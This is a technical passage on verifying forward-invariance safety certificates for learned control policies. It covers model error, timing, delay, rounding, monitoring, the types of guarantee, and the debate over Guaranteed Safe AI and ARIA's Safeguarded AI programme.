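In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) verify a certificate for a small racing car. A solver checks that the certified set is invariant under a fixed backup policy, using a ReLU network in place of the real closed loop. During driving, a safety filter predicts one step ahead and switches to the backup policy if the intended action would lead out of the set. Their safety proposition assumes that the network and the real closed loop agree exactly at every state in the certified set, which a trained network will almost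 never satisfy. Allowing a mismatch of up to w̄ > 0 would require every predicted successor to be inside the set by a margin of L_h w̄, which generally means a smaller set or more training.

Clement and colleagues report no constraint violations in a physics simulator or with a real car on a circuit it had not driven before. These runs are good evidence about the states the car visited, but the proposition requires the error bound to hold at the other states too.

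Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, likewise assume that the transition function is a known ReLU network. They argue that such networks can represent many systems exactly or approximately. When the representation is approximate, model error affects their guarantee more than it would affect an invariance certificate. An invariance proof needs room for an error of only w̄ at each step. They instead prove safety for a fixed number of steps by following all possible states forwards, so an error of w̄ per step can grow to w̄(1 + L_F + … + L_F^(K−1)) after K steps, which is 209w̄ for K = 50 and L_F = 1.05.

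A low test error does not establish w̄. Suppose the learned model of the running example is perfect except on a strip of width 0.002 at the right-hand edge of S, where the real next state is 0.2 further right than predicted. The average error over S is only 0.0002, but the real system moves from 1 to 1.07, outside S. The test data may also come from a different policy and contain few of the actions that π takes. Conformal methods turn test errors into a bound, but that bound holds with a stated probability rather than at every state.

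### What data cannot establish

To bound the model error between measured states, we can use the covering argument again. Suppose an engineer measures the real next state from the centre of each of the 16 cells and finds differences of at most 0.02 from the model, with a measurement error of up to 0.005. If the difference between system and model has a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, then

w̄ = 0.02 + 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.0625 = 0.056,

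which is within the budget. The weak point is the constant 0.5, because a physical system has no weights from which to compute it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* that measurements alone cannot bound a system's next state in a region without data. Suppose the planned trajectory for a fixed sequence of actions passes through a region not covered by the finite set of observed transitions. Adding a small bump to the real dynamics there, in either direction, gives two systems that fit the data equally well but have different next states. A sound verifier must allow for both. If nothing limits the bump's height, the verifier must either decline or return an infinitely wide range of possible states. If the bump's height and steepness are limited, the range can be finite, but its width must still be greater than zero.

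Their theorem concerns plans over a finite horizon, but the same construction applies to invariance. We can change the real dynamics in a tiny ball around any unmeasured state of S so that the state's successor lies outside S, without changing any of the measurements. A finite data set therefore cannot prove that S is invariant unless we have a bound from another source on how quickly the dynamics can vary.

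The certifier ForeReach takes a Lipschitz bound on the model error as an input. It rejects the bound if two measured errors differ by more than the bound and the noise allow, but passing this test doesn't confirm the bound, because the test checks only sampled pairs. In one experiment, the steepest change found in the model error was about 32 times the declared bound, yet every observation was consistent with that bound. ForeReach certified the plan, and the simulated vehicle hit the obstacle. Even when the false bound was halved, the test rejected it in only nine of 140 conditions.

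In the 16-cell example, increasing the constant from 0.5 to 16 would raise w̄ from 0.056 to about 1.03, ten times the budget. The constant has to come from knowledge of the physics, such as equations of motion with guaranteed ranges for mass and friction. Huang and colleagues also allow a certified bound on a learned error model, but only together with an independent bound on the error that model does not capture.

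More data can be misleading when it all comes from the same region. A simulation study of a six-state vehicle compared ForeReach with a method that fits one error bound to all observations. As observations along a fixed corridor increased from 25 to 400, the fitted bound's coverage of trajectories outside the corridor fell from 42% to 4.5%, because the bound narrowed without any new information about the states there. At 400 observations, ForeReach certified 98% of the safe plans inside the corridor and none of the plans that left it.

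*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee from such methods is either deterministic or holds with a stated confidence, depending on how experimenters collect the data. They must also repeatedly start the system from chosen states, which the survey calls challenging and time-consuming. This may be infeasible for states close to a crash.

### Motion between control updates

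Software usually holds each action constant until the next update, and the system might leave the constraint set and return in between.

A drone is at distance d = 0.2 metres from a wall and approaching it at 2 m/s. Its controller updates every 0.5 seconds and commands a constant acceleration of 8 m/s² away from the wall. By this calculation, the drone would again be 0.2 metres from the wall at the next update and moving away, so both sampled states satisfy d ≥ 0. Halfway between the updates, however, d would be 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.25 = −0.05 metres, so the drone would have hit the wall.

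Bounding how far the state can move between updates closes this gap. If the state moves no faster than M and updates are τ apart, it is always within Mτ/2 of one of the two neighbouring sampled states. The system is therefore safe at all times if S lies at least Mτ/2 inside the constraint set. For the drone, this margin is 0.5 metres. A bound on acceleration allows a smaller margin, because a distance whose acceleration never exceeds a can dip at most aτ²/8 below the straight line between two samples. For the drone, that is 0.25 metres, which equals the dip in the example. At 50 updates per second, the speed bound requires a margin of two centimetres and the acceleration bound 0.4 millimetres.

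The engineer then needs a new certificate for the smaller S, because a subset of a forward-invariant set need not be forward-invariant.

The running example doesn't need this shrinking. With the action held constant, the state of ẋ = x + u moves in one direction for the whole interval, so it stays between its two sampled values. The generic speed bound doesn't use this fact and would shrink S to about [−0.93, 0.93].

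*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) computes the motion between updates instead of using a generic bound. It divides time into short intervals and encloses all the states the system can pass through in each. Each enclosure is a polynomial plus an error interval. To validate the error interval, the method puts a trial interval through the differential equation and checks that the result lies inside the trial interval. If it doesn't, the method enlarges the trial interval and tries again. The method uses linear bound propagation to bound the neural controller's output and a box around the state estimate to account for the initial sensor error.

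Shen and Chou use these enclosures for planning over finite horizons, in up to 72 dimensions. An invariance proof could compute one from each cell of S and check that it stays within the constraint set and ends in S. This would require enclosing the solutions of a differential equation for each cell instead of evaluating F once, and the equation would have to be correct. Shen and Chou assume the equation is available, either from physics or as a learned network, and the previous problem returns if it is learned.

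Timing also affects the sampled states. In the running example, the exact next state under a constant action is 1.1052x + 0.1052u, which differs from the model's straight-line step by up to 0.0066 on S. If an update can arrive 20 milliseconds late, the state moves by up to another 0.029. w̄ should include both amounts, which together use about a third of the 0.1015 budget.

### Delay and memory

A policy that acts on an old measurement has an estimation error equal to the distance the state has moved since the measurement. Suppose the policy in the running example always uses the measurement from the previous update. In S, the action's magnitude is at most 2.285, so the state moves at most 0.1 + 0.2285 = 0.3285 per update. With ē = 0.3285, the sensor term is 0.0985, which leaves only 0.003 of the budget for everything else. The 16-cell certificate therefore covers a delay of one update, provided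 that the measurement in use at the start is also in S and within 0.3285 of the true state. A delay of two updates doubles the possible error and the check fails, but this doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

Adding the previous measurement to the state describes the delay exactly. The running example then has two state variables, so a grid with 16 cells per axis grows from 16 cells to 256. The square of all pairs of current state and previous measurement is not invariant, because when the current state is 1 and the previous measurement is −1, the policy pushes the wrong way and the next state is 1.3285. The smaller set of pairs whose two values differ by at most 0.3285 is invariant.

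Recurrent networks, filters and integrators carry stored values from one step to the next. The action then depends on those values and is not a function of x alone, so checks at the states x_i cannot establish what happens at the next step. The engineer has to include the stored values in the state or bound their effect on the action.

The physical system can have memory too. A car's brakes weaken as they heat up, so two cars with the same distance and speed can stop at different points. The model must then include brake temperature as a state variable, or w̄ must allow for the hottest brakes that can occur.

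A policy may observe only part of the state. In Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), *ContractionPPO*, a four-legged robot's policy receives the joint configuration, while the certificate also uses the position and velocity of the robot's centre of mass, which are available only in simulation. If the observation is a function o(x) of the current state, the closed loop f(x, π(o(x))) is still a function of x. The covering proof then works with L_π replaced by L_π times the Lipschitz constant of o, and its grid must cover the variables that the robot cannot observe. In operation, the robot's observations may not show whether it is in S, so some other argument must establish that it starts there.

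Zinage and colleagues assume a bounded disturbance and certify a different property, that nearby trajectories converge towards one another. During training, they add a penalty when the convergence condition fails at a simulated state. They use the networks' Lipschitz constants to derive bounds that extend the result to the real robot.

### Rounding and errors in the verifier

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the deployed policy is not quite the function that the proof describes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network with rounding is not Lipschitz. If a computer stores an output in steps of 0.01, a change of one millionth in the input may move the output by one step, which is 10,000 times the change in the input. Closer inputs give larger ratios.

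The remedy is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and add a separate bound, ū, on how far rounding can move the action it outputs. Murray computes ū layer by layer, checks that no intermediate value becomes too large to store, and adds L_h L_fu ū to the robust inequality. The method requires activation functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU. This excludes tanh, so the policy in the running example would need an additional bound on the error of the tanh routine.

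Rounding is usually negligible beside the other errors. If it changes the action by 10⁻⁶, the next state in the running example moves by 10⁻⁷, a millionth of the budget. This is consistent with Murray's experiments on three ordinarily trained image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, where certificates failed only for perturbations of about 10⁻⁶ or less, far below any size of practical interest. With 16-bit arithmetic, certificates failed for perturbations of up to almost 0.01. Murray also altered the weights to produce networks with nearly the same accuracy but much larger rounding errors, and certificates for these networks were false at the standard perturbation sizes. The Lipschitz constants were unchanged, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot detect the difference.

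The result can also depend on the hardware. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 from left to right, but to 1 if the subtraction comes first. Parallel processors may change the order of additions from run to run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can correctly bound the output of the exact network and still fail to bound the output of the deployed one. A rounding bound must therefore hold for the number format in use and for every order of operations the hardware may use. Murray's error formula for sums of products holds for any order, but the machine-checked proof covers only one. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have known limits.

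The verifier also makes rounding errors when it computes h(F(x_i)), the Lipschitz constants and the covering radius, so a check that passes by less than those errors proves nothing. Interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards avoids this problem, as does exact arithmetic with fractions, which is much slower. Szász and colleagues note that some solvers for exact encodings also contain heuristics that break soundness.

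Finally, the verifier may have bugs. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the proof does not cover the separate Python program that produced the results. Covering certificates are easier to recheck than most because the verifier can save its list of cells, constants and margins, and a short independent program can then confirm that the cells cover S and that each one passes.

### Monitoring the assumptions

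With ū as a bound on all errors in the action, from the actuator as well as from rounding, and ρ as a bound on the verifier's own rounding error, the complete check is

h(F(x_i)) ≥ L_r ε + L_h[w̄ + L_fu(L_π ē + ū)] + ρ.

Data recorded in operation may show that some of these bounds are false. If the assumptions hold, the next estimate differs from the predicted state F(x̂) by at most w̄ + L_fu ū + (1 + L_fx)ē. In the running example with ē = 0.1, w̄ = 0.0715 and ū = 0, this limit is 0.2815. A larger difference proves that at least one assumption is false. Smaller differences don't confirm the assumptions, because the system may not have visited the states where they fail.

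*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests the barrier condition itself at runtime for systems with unknown random disturbances. The monitor accumulates statistical evidence against the certificate and keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. With α = 1, an observed violation means the system has already left S, so a stricter α or the prediction error described above gives earlier warning.

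| Assumption | Where it enters | Evidence needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate and disturbances are bounded | L_h w̄ | Worst-case ranges for loads, friction and other parameters | Prediction errors above the limit |
| A learned model is close to the real system | L_h w̄ | Measurements that cover S and a Lipschitz bound from physics | Two measured errors that differ by more than the bound allows |
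| The state estimate is within ē | L_h L_fu L_π ē | Worst-case sensor error, not the average | Disagreement with an independent sensor |
| The actuator delivers the command | L_h L_fu ū | Tests over the full range of load, wear and temperature | A gap between commanded and measured action |
| The system stays safe between updates | Distance from S to the edge of the constraint set | A bound on speed or acceleration, or an enclosure of the motion | Violations in a faster recording |
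| Updates arrive on time | w̄ for late updates, ē for old measurements | Worst-case computing and communication times | Late or missing time stamps |
| The state includes all memory | Extra state variables, or w̄ | A list of everything that persists between steps | Different successors after the same state and action |
| Rounding in the policy is small | L_h L_fu ū | A bound for the deployed number format and hardware | Different actions from the same input on two machines |
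| The verifier computes correctly | ρ | Outward rounding and an independent recheck | A cell that fails at higher precision |

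## What the proved statement says about behaviour, and what it leaves out

When every check passes, the covering theorem and the induction together prove this statement:

Under the policy with weights θ, the state x_k is in S at every step k ≥ 0, for every starting state x₀ in S and every sequence of errors within the stated bounds.

Since S lies within the constraint set, the system satisfies its constraints at every step. With a perfect sensor and a single bound w̄ on all other errors, the statement in symbols is

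∀ x₀ ∈ S, ∀ (w₀, w₁, …) with ‖w_j‖ ≤ w̄, ∀ k ≥ 0: x_k ∈ S,

where ∀ means "for every". The weights have no such symbol, because the proof concerns one θ and retraining the network requires a new proof. Many other guarantees for learned controllers sound similar but replace one of the three "everys" with something weaker.

### Starting states and disturbances

In the tanh example, S = [−1, 1] and the next state is 1.1x − 0.3 tanh(x). The theorem doesn't apply to a start at x = 2, which lies outside S, but the system still moves to 1.911 on the first step and enters S on the ninth.

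A trajectory starting at 3 diverges, but so slowly that a short test would miss it. The state is 3.001 after one step, 3.02 after ten and above 4.5 after 50. The boundary between recovery and divergence is at about 2.985, where the policy's correction cancels the growth. Both trajectories violate the specification from the beginning, but the difference between them matters if a disturbance pushes the system out of S. To know which states the system can recover from, an engineer needs a separate proof for a larger region.

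An error above its stated bound violates an assumption of the proof, but the state may stay in S anyway. For example, an error of 0.2 at x = 0.5 gives a next state of at most 0.611, which is in S, so the theorem applies again from there. The same error at x = 1 can push the state to 1.07, which is outside S, and then the theorem no longer applies.

### Length of time

Finite-horizon verification proves safety only for steps k up to K, instead of for every k. For each of these steps, the verifier computes a set containing every state the system can reach from a starting set S₀ and checks that it includes no unsafe states. Wu and colleagues give the example of a drone that needs 50 steps to pass a series of obstacles. They chose this kind of proof because forward invariance has been very hard to establish for anything but simple dynamics. They report verified horizons up to ten times longer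 than those of earlier methods. They also train several controllers and choose one according to the starting state, so each proof covers one controller and the part of S₀ assigned to it.

A K-step proof can be correct for a policy that later fails from almost every starting state. One example is the unsafe policy u = +3 tanh(x) with S₀ = [−0.1, 0.1]. The largest state grows to 0.140, then 0.196, and reaches 0.984 at step 7, so the system is safe for seven steps from every state in S₀. At step 8, the largest state is 1.308, which is outside S, and every trajectory except the one starting at zero eventually leaves S.

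When states are followed forwards, the enclosures also become more conservative as the horizon grows, as Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. Under the safe policy u = −3 tanh(x), the states that start in [−0.1, 0.1] shrink to within about 0.021 of zero after seven steps. But an enclosure based on the composed constant 1.4 grows by 40% per step and passes 1 at the seventh, so it proves safety for only six steps. The invariance proof uses the same constant and covers all time with four checks, because it starts again from S at every step.

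More precise enclosures, such as Shen and Chou's, reduce this problem.

We can extend a K-step proof to all time if every state reachable at step K is back in S₀. The same proof then applies to each following block of K steps, even though the system may leave S₀ within a block.

Some verifiers prove only that the policy never chooses a forbidden action in a given region of states, without following the system over time. Marzari and colleagues call this step-wise verification, and all but one of the formal methods in their table of tools are of this kind. For the car, a verifier might prove that the policy brakes fully whenever the wall is less than 10 metres away. A car with this policy still crashes if it is 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s.

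### Every state or most runs

Probabilistic guarantees weaken the requirement that the policy be safe from every starting state. Suppose the car's policy fails only in the one-centimetre patch from the earlier example, and no trajectory enters the patch from outside. If starting states are drawn as in that example, a run is safe with probability 0.99999995. The invariance statement is still false, because the policy fails when the car starts in the patch.

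A certificate can also be probabilistic because the checked states are drawn at random. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* proves its covering theorem for every state, then derives how many samples are needed to cover the set with a stated probability. In the tanh example, randomly drawn states may land near the edge of S, where the margin is only 0.1285, so the composed constant requires a covering radius below 0.092. By a simple calculation, 215 uniform draws achieve this with probability at least 99.9%, whereas four well-placed states gave the same proof with certainty.

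The 99.9% is the probability that the samples cover S. If they do, every state is safe, not just 99.9% of them. In one dimension, the engineer can check coverage with certainty by sorting the samples and looking for gaps.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction replaces the physical error bound with one estimated from runs. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic procedure. The engineer runs the policy from n randomly drawn starting states and records the largest model error in each run. With the results sorted, the bound r is the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. (Here α is the permitted failure probability, unrelated to the α in the barrier condition.)

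The largest error in a new run, started in the same way, exceeds r with probability at most α. If the policy satisfies the barrier inequality with enough margin for an error of r, then

P(x(t) ∈ S for all t in [0, T]) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, r is the 95th smallest error. For α = 0.001, the bound is infinite unless there are at least 999 runs.

This method doesn't need the Lipschitz constant of the physical system, which can't be determined from data. But the guarantee covers only runs of limited length T whose starting states come from the same distribution as those of the calibration runs. The probability is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, about one set in 20 gives a bound that holds for less than 91% of new runs. The covering proof is still needed to show that the network satisfies the barrier inequality with margin r at every state.

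The calibration runs must also come from the policy that the engineer deploys. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a system that must keep x ≥ 0 and whose real state moves in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. A constant action of −1 moves the real state upwards, so all the calibration runs are safe. For runs of length 1 and α = 0.05, the model error is large enough to make r about 6.3. A safety filter with this margin commands an action of at least +6.3 at x = 0, which immediately drives the real state out of the set. This problem doesn't arise for a network with fixed weights. For controllers that depend on r, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose updating the policy in stages and bounding how much each update can increase the model error.

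### Tests over episodes

A statistical test needs neither a model nor access to the weights. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) ran four trained policies in each of three simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes per setting, and computed upper bounds on the failure rates with 90% confidence. In the best result, a simulated walking robot trained with a safety constraint had no safety violations in 10,000 episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.0004 on the violation rate, or 400 violations per million episodes.

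GS and colleagues count a violation only if an episode's total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. An episode may therefore include some unsafe behaviour and still count as safe, whereas an invariance certificate allows none.

These bounds hold only for the tested conditions. In a task where a simulated robot moves to a goal, the same training method produced a policy that failed in 2.9% of episodes, within the 5% limit, either by exceeding the safety budget or by not completing the task. With noise added to both its observations and its actions, at a level of 0.1 on the scale GS and colleagues use, it failed in 68% of episodes. With the same level of noise on the actions alone, it failed in 3.0%, so most of the increase came from the observation noise. An invariance certificate also depends on its noise bounds, but within them it covers every possible sequence of errors, while the test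 covers only the kind of noise it sampled.

### Limits on expected cost

Much of safe reinforcement learning uses a constrained Markov decision process. The environment returns a cost for unsafe behaviour alongside the reward, and training maximises the expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit d.

A limit on average cost can still allow serious failures. A policy with a cost of 100 in a quarter of its episodes and zero in the rest meets a limit of 25 exactly. Many formulations also discount later costs. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

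If costs are never negative and the limit d is 0, meeting the limit on expected cost means that violations have probability zero under the distribution of starting states. That is close to an invariance guarantee, but training only estimates the expectation from samples. Wu and colleagues therefore label the limit on expected cost "empirically satisfied" and K-step safety "mathematically verified" in their formulation.

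A trained policy may also exceed the cost limit used in training. GS and colleagues trained two of their four policies per task with a cost limit of 25. One of these, for the walking robot, exceeded the budget of 100 in 80% of test episodes. If costs are never negative, its average cost was at least 79. That is more than three times the training limit, though the two figures are not directly comparable if the limit applied to discounted costs.

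| Guarantee | Starting states | Length of time | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward invariance | Every state in S | Unlimited | No violation while the assumptions hold |
| K-step proof | Every state in S₀ | K steps | A violation at step K + 1 |
| Conformal bound | Drawn like the calibration runs | Up to T | Violations in a fraction α of runs |
| Test over episodes | Drawn like the test episodes | One episode | Failures at any rate up to the bound |
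| Expected-cost limit | Drawn from a fixed distribution | One episode, or discounted | Rare runs with very high costs |

### What the specification leaves out

Even the strongest guarantee in the table can hold for a useless machine. A robot that never moves keeps every set of states forward-invariant. The Lipschitz check would fail at the edge of S, where a motionless robot has no margin, but a slight inward movement fixes that. A car that always brakes fully also keeps its safe set invariant, but it never reaches a destination.

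GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy either breaks the safety budget or doesn't complete the task, because a policy could otherwise avoid violations by ending every episode immediately. In a driving task, a policy trained without a safety constraint always completed the task but broke the safety budget in 19.5% of episodes. Adding noise to its observations reduced violations to 13.8%, an improvement by the safety measure alone, but the policy then failed to complete the task in 81% of episodes.

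A certificate proves very little about a policy's behaviour if S is very small. In the tanh example, the set containing only the state 0 is forward-invariant, and one evaluation proves it. The same is true for the unsafe policy u = +3 tanh(x), which drives every other state away from 0. A certificate should therefore come with the size of its set or, better, a list of states that the set must contain. In *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, the engineer specifies the states from which the system must be safe, and the certified set has to include all of them.

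The proof doesn't cover harms that the state leaves out. The car's state contains its distance to the wall and its speed, but not the traffic behind it. Suppose another car follows 5 metres behind at the same 10 m/s, and its driver takes one second to react before braking at 5 m/s². The certified car stops in 10 metres, but the one behind needs 20 and hits it. The certificate is still correct because the first car never touched the wall.

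To cover this collision, the engineer has to add the gap and the other car's speed to the state, which doubles the number of dimensions, and assume a bound on the driver's reaction time. The engineer must then remove some states from S, because if the wall is 10 metres ahead and the other car is 5 metres behind, no action avoids both collisions.

### Proving that the system reaches its goal

A reach-while-avoid certificate rules out a robot that stays safe by never moving. It needs a function V of the state that is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount c at every step until the system reaches the goal. Because V can't fall below zero, a system starting from x₀ must reach the goal within V(x₀)/c steps, rounded up. The certificate also has to prove that the system avoids unsafe states on the way.

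In the tanh example, let the goal be the states within 0.1 of zero, and let V be the distance to the edge of this region. V falls by 0.3 tanh(|x|) − 0.1|x| per step, which is at least 0.0199 for |x| between 0.1 and 1. (V can fall by less on the step that reaches the goal.) From x = 1, V is 0.9, so the system reaches the goal within 46 steps. It actually takes 12. The car that always brakes fails this test once it stops short of its destination.

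Reaching the goal region doesn't imply staying there. Showing that the system stays requires another invariance proof, for the goal region, which is easy here because the state shrinks by about 20% per step near zero.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) applies such certificates to a simulated spacecraft that must dock in a two-dimensional region. The method trains V as a network, uses a solver to find states where the conditions fail, and retrains on them. For large regions, it combines a sequence of simpler certificates. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares three approaches to the docking problem. Such certificates could prove both safety and arrival. An inductive argument over several consecutive steps proved arrival when training was designed to make verification easier.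 Reachability analysis, which follows sets of states forwards, gave no formal guarantee.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to secure AI systems in general with proofs of this form. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world.
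- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

A forward invariance certificate fits this scheme. The dynamics f and their error bounds are the world model, the constraint set is the specification, and the covering check is the verifier.

The largest public test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In its applications strand, nine teams worked on quantitative guarantees for fields such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team planned to use reinforcement learning to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries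 on the power grid. The announcement says that a lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting such methods.

Dalrymple has since stopped the strand of the programme that was to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the strand went to software tools for modelling and proof.

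ARIA then moved the applications strand towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA attributes this to the speed of AI progress, which it says had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The existing projects continue to their scheduled end. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

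None of these reasons is a technical finding about certificates. But the cancelled call would have funded the applications closest to certified control policies, so the programme will produce less evidence about them than ARIA first planned. Ammann's updated thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, still lists barrier functions among the certificates the tools should support, and industrial control and robotics among possible applications.

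### The dispute over world models and specifications

Critics say the proof is easier than modelling the physical world it is meant to cover. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. It adds that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to get accurate enough models and data about the starting conditions.

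Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. *Specifications Don't Exist*, by the formal methods company Galois, suggests that with a good specification, verifying a system is "not difficult, merely expensive". It argues that most real systems are not easy to specify, unlike compilers and operating-system kernels. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* goes further and argues that any specification of harm is necessarily incomplete.

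Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that even a network with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. This matters less for control policies, which are often tiny. The policies GS and colleagues tested have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Ammann's thesis also partly avoids the problem. In her plan, large AI models write software, controllers and proofs, and a small trusted program checks the results, so nobody has to verify the large models themselves.

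One proponent, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions, partly because AI systems are likely to become much better at mathematics. Martinez Suñe disputes that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, since the specification may instead limit the probability of harm. Ammann's thesis gives an example of such a limit, measured against what would happen if the system did nothing. She expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people examine them.

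Bounding the probability of harm makes the guarantee more realistic, but that probability still comes from a world model. A bound means little once conditions differ from those it assumed, as shown by the robot whose failure rate rose from 2.9% to 68%. If harm is measured against doing nothing, a system that does nothing always passes, so usefulness again needs its own specification.

The proponents' other answer to an imperfect model is over-approximation, in which the model allows for more behaviour than the real system can show. The bound w̄ does this for a control policy, but the proof fails if w̄ exceeds the policy's slack. A model that allows for everything is always sound, but it can't be used to prove anything useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that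 an AI system must not exploit it, as a proof about a system that talks to people would require.

A proof takes its assumptions as given, and runtime monitoring can reveal that one of them is false. A commenter in the same discussion is therefore mistaken to object that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Another largely agrees with the critics but thinks the part of the plan about software security is worth keeping.

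The objection is therefore stronger in some fields than in others. For a braking car, a few variables and measurable bounds may be enough, provided that the engineer includes the traffic behind it. Software has an advantage because its behaviour follows from code that a verifier can read, although a specification may still omit something important. For systems whose effects depend on people, the objection stands until someone produces a world model that is both sound and precise enough to prove something useful. Ammann lists how quickly verification can spread from cybersecurity to other fields as one of the programme's open questions.

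## Guarantees about behaviour during training

A forward invariance certificate covers one set of weights, but training produces thousands of them, and the system may run under many of these while it gathers data. When a paper calls a learning method safe, it may be making any of four claims:

- The final policy is safe: it keeps S forward-invariant.
- Data gathering was safe: the system never left S while it collected data.
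- Every policy was safe: each policy that training produced keeps S forward-invariant.
- Training converges to a safe policy: if it ran forever, the weights would approach values that keep S forward-invariant.

The certificate proves only the claim about the final policy.

### Which claims imply which

Suppose training adjusts the output weight θ of the policy u = −θ tanh(x), so that the next state is 1.1x − 0.1θ tanh(x). From x = 1, the next state is 1.1 − 0.0762θ, which lies in S = [−1, 1] only if θ is at least about 1.313. If θ grows from 0 to 3 during training, the final policy is the one that passed the covering check with four evaluations, but every earlier policy with θ below about 1.313 leaves S from x = 1 in one step.

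Other training runs give other combinations:

| Training run | Final policy safe | Data gathering safe | Every policy safe | Converges to a safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ rises from 0 to 3, episodes start anywhere in S | yes | no | no | yes |
| θ rises from 0 to 3, episodes start within 0.1 of zero and last 20 steps | yes | yes | no | yes |
| θ approaches 1.313 from below and training stops, same short episodes | no | yes | no | yes |
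| θ rises from 1.4 to 3, with noise of up to 0.1 on each action, episodes start anywhere in S | yes | no | yes | yes |
| θ falls from 3 towards 1, but training stops at 1.5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the short episodes the state grows by at most 10% per step, so it never exceeds 0.1 × 1.1²⁰ = 0.67, however bad the policy is. The absence of violations during data gathering may therefore be due more to the starting states than to the policy.

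The noise in the fourth run is typical of reinforcement learning, which perturbs actions at random to find better ones. At θ = 1.4 the policy takes the state from 1 to 0.9934, but noise of 0.1 can raise that to 1.0034. The policy itself is safe, but the system executed the perturbed actions instead.

Only two implications hold. If every policy during training was safe, the final policy is safe. Data gathering was also safe if every policy was safe, each episode started in S, and the noise stayed within ū, the action error that each policy has enough margin to tolerate.

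### Hardware and simulation

In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) accept violations during training because a violation in simulation damages nothing. Their policy learns to avoid obstacles in a simulator and then flies a physical quadrotor without further training. For a project of this kind, the claim that matters is about the final policy, and a certificate addresses it directly.

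Learning on hardware is different because a failure during training can destroy the robot. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when the dynamics are uncertain, every interaction with the real system is a kind of exploration and may end in catastrophic failure.

Many projects do most of the training in simulation and some fine-tuning on the robot. Safety during data gathering then matters once training moves to the robot. In the example, an engineer could raise θ to 2 in simulation before starting on the hardware. At θ = 2, the slack at the edge of S is 0.052, and action noise of 0.1 moves the state by only 0.01, so the first policy on the hardware is safe even with the noise. The engineer has to repeat this argument for each later policy.

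### Growing a verified region

One way to keep a system safe while it gathers data is to start in a small region where safety is already proved and enlarge that region as data come in. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known early method. It fits a statistical model of the dynamics with error bands and checks a Lyapunov condition at grid points, using a Lipschitz constant to cover the states in between. The system explores only inside the verified region. New data narrow the error bands, so the next check may verify a larger region.

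For example, suppose the policy is u = −3 tanh(x) and the real next state differs from the model's by an unknown amount e(x). The engineer knows only that e(0) = 0 and that e has a Lipschitz constant of 0.15. The error at x is then at most 0.15|x|, and the interval [−s, s] is invariant if 0.3 tanh(s) − 0.1s ≥ 0.15s. This holds up to about s = 0.79, so the engineer can prove without any data that [−0.79, 0.79] is safe, but can't prove that S is.

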